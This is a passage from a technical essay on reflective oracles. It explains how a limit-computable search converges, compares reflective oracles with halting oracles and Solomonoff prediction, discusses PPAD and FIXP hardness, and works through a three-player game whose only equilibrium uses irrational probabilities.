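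The search therefore returns to stage 2 and changes the answer to 3/4, which lets it reach 5/8 at stage 3. Contrarian now outputs 0 with probability 5/8 − 1/8 = 1/2, which isn't above 1/2, so 5/8 passes. After that, the only answers that pass are 9/16 at stage 4, 17/32 at stage 5, and so on, approaching the correct value of 1/2.

### Why the search settles

The reductions in step 2 ensure that the test never overestimates how often a machine produces an output. If we rounded a true reflective oracle's answers to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, the resulting table would pass at every stage. Since reflective oracles exist, there is an infinite sequence of passing tables, each compatible with the one before.

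Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search can go back to it only finitely many times. The table at stage 1 eventually stops changing, then the table at stage 2, and so on. Later changes keep shrinking, so each answer converges.

The answers it converges to form a reflective oracle. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above p, the test detects this once k is large enough, and from then on only the answer 1 passes. The same reasoning applies to output 0.

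The reduction of 2⁻ᵏ comes from Wyeth and colleagues. The 2016 version used a reduction half as large, which is slightly too small to support its claim that the measured probabilities never fall from one stage to the next. The later paper also extends the search to machines with more than two outputs. It adds checks that each output has a single cutoff and that a machine's cutoffs can add up to 1.

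### What converging guesses are worth

Once the table at stage 10 has settled, its answers are within 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, of their final values, but it is hard to know when it has settled. A machine might do nothing for a trillion steps and then output 0. If the search had assigned that machine the answer 1 at an early stage, the mistake would show up only after a trillion stages.

No rule for when to stop can solve this. Suppose a program runs the search, always stops and reports its current guess. We can build Spoiler from that program. The correct answer about Spoiler is 0 if the reported guess is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so the guess is wrong by at least 1/2. A program that always answered 1/2 would never be wrong by more than 1/2.

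The search is also far too slow to run. There are 3 possible tables at stage 1, 25 at stage 2, 729 at stage 3 and about 10³⁰ at stage 10, though the search doesn't have to visit all of them. Even at stage 10, it has tested machines for only ten steps, and few interesting programs finish that quickly.

Limit-computability is therefore mainly a theoretical guarantee. It means strategies computed with this oracle are limit-computable too, including those of the learning players that converge to equilibrium. But Leike and colleagues point out that an ideal agent's best strategy may not even be limit-computable in an environment that can only be approximated from below.

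The result also shows that this reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. With a halting oracle, a program can check whether a guess will ever move more than 0.01 from its current value, because a search for such a change halts only if there is one. The program can repeat this check until the answer is no, at which point the current guess is within 0.01 of the final value.

Programs cannot use the limit-computable reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. If they could, they could then calculate that oracle's own answer probabilities, and one such program would be Spoiler. A player with a halting oracle could therefore predict the probabilities of players who use this reflective oracle, but those players could not in general predict the player with the halting oracle.

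Wyeth and colleagues suggest that limit-computability makes it "at least distantly plausible" that people's beliefs about each other contain a grain of truth. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it might stop. But limit-computability only guarantees what happens after an unknown and possibly enormous number of steps, so it is weak evidence about people, who must decide within minutes.

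### Oracles and environments that differ in difficulty

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. A reflective oracle may give any answer about a machine that never halts, so its answers about an infinite list of such machines could store any infinite sequence of zeros and ones. There are uncountably many such sequences, but only countably many programs that could compute an oracle in the limit.

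One of these sequences records which programs halt. A reflective oracle that stored it would let programs solve the halting problem, but the limit-computable oracle doesn't let them do this. According to Wyeth and colleagues, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them. Distributions that ordinary programs can calculate to any precision are computable with every reflective oracle. It is an open question whether any others are.

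With a fixed limit-computable reflective oracle, programs can produce every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any precision. They can also produce some for which no ordinary program can do this, such as an environment that outputs the oracle's answer to query n in round n. Calculating that environment's probabilities would mean calculating the oracle's answers.

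All of these environments are limit-computable, but they don't include every limit-computable environment. One that is excluded is the environment that reveals in round n whether program n halts. If a program could produce it using the oracle, the oracle would solve the halting problem.

Predictors at the same level can still differ in what they learn. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every program that might be generating the data. It can approximate the probability of a history from below, but as Kusum explains, its forecasts are in general only limit-computable. A forecast divides the probability of a longer history by that of a shorter one, so it can rise or fall as the two estimates increase. If the estimates start at 0.1 for the longer history and 0.2 for the shorter one, the forecast is 50%. It falls to 25% when the shorter history's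 estimate rises to 0.4, then rises to 75% when the longer history's estimate reaches 0.3.

If a reflective oracle is limit-computable, so is the version of Solomonoff's predictor that uses it, and this version can learn more than the original. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that someone who chooses the odd bits using the original predictor's forecasts can keep its forecasts for the even bits from converging to the rule. Kusum proves that the reflective version always learns the rule. Programs with the oracle can use the reflective predictor's forecasts, so one of its hypotheses follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor on odd ones. The predictor can't do much worse than this hypothesis overall, so its errors on the even bits must approach zero.

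### When only finitely many queries matter

The argument with Spoiler needs an oracle that can answer questions about any machine. A particular game may involve only a few queries. For some finite sets of queries, the simpler existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues reduces finding the answers to finding a Nash equilibrium. A program can then compute the answers to any chosen precision if the payoffs are fractions.

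This can still take a very long time. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A standard example is a huge network of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one out, and a short program computes where they go. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends.

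Such a point must exist because there are finitely many points, and the rule about arrows prevents a path from returning to one it has already visited. But if each point is labeled with 100 bits, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ points. Following a path through that many at a billion points per second would take about 40 trillion years.

"Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of one, and most researchers doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved it. The same doubt applies to reflective oracles. Players who use one play an equilibrium, so a fast way to answer their queries would also be a fast way to find equilibria. These results concern the hardest cases, and many small games are easy to solve.

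### Why three players can need irrational probabilities

A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions too. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between the actions the other uses. Once we know which actions each player uses, these conditions are linear equations, so solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

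With three players, the probability that two others both take certain actions is a product of two unknowns. The equations can then contain squares, and their solutions can contain square roots. The following game, in which each player shows heads or tails, has no equilibrium in fractions:

- Alice gets a safe payoff if she shows tails. If she shows heads, she gets 1 if Bob shows heads and 0 if he doesn't.
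- Bob gets the same safe payoff if he shows heads. If he shows tails, he gets 1 if Alice shows heads and 0 if she doesn't.
- Carol gets 1/2 if she shows tails. If she shows heads, she gets 0 if Alice and Bob both show heads, and 1 otherwise.
- The safe payoff is 3/4 if Carol shows heads and 1/2 if she shows tails.

Let m be the expected safe payoff, which is between 1/2 and 3/4. If Bob showed heads with probability above m, Alice would always show heads, and Bob would then always show tails. If he showed heads with probability below m, Alice would always show tails, and Bob would then always show heads. Both cases are contradictory, so Bob shows heads with probability m. He is therefore indifferent between heads and tails, so Alice also shows heads with probability m.

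Carol expects 1 − m² from heads and 1/2 from tails. If heads were better, she would always show heads, which would make m equal 3/4 and tails better. If tails were better, she would always show tails, which would make m equal 1/2 and heads better. The two payoffs must therefore be equal, so m² = 1/2. In the only equilibrium, Alice and Bob each show heads with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Carol does so with probability 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83.

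A program can calculate these numbers to any number of digits but can't write them as fractions. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis therefore introduced FIXP in 2007, a class of problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic and taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium in a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete.

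If we accept strategies from which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching, the problem is in PPAD again. An oracle based on such strategies would be nearly right about most queries. It could be badly wrong when a machine's probability is very close to the threshold p, because the player representing that query would lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong answer. These strategies can also be far from every exact equilibrium.

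### Practical approximations

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their results were purely theoretical, but they took the limit-computable construction as a sign that practical methods could follow. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* repeats this hope. A small search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no practical approximation of a reflective oracle, though it could easily have missed one. Meulemans and colleagues base their use of reflective oracles on the existence theorem, which provides no algorithm.

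The most direct way the theory offers to compute an oracle's answers is to solve the game for a finite set of queries, but the game grows quickly. Ten queries with at most three calls each need 70 players, as calculated earlier. A full payoff table for 70 players with two actions each would have 2⁷⁰ rows, or about 10²¹. The payoffs follow short rules, so a program wouldn't have to write out the table, but it would still have to find an equilibrium among 70 players.
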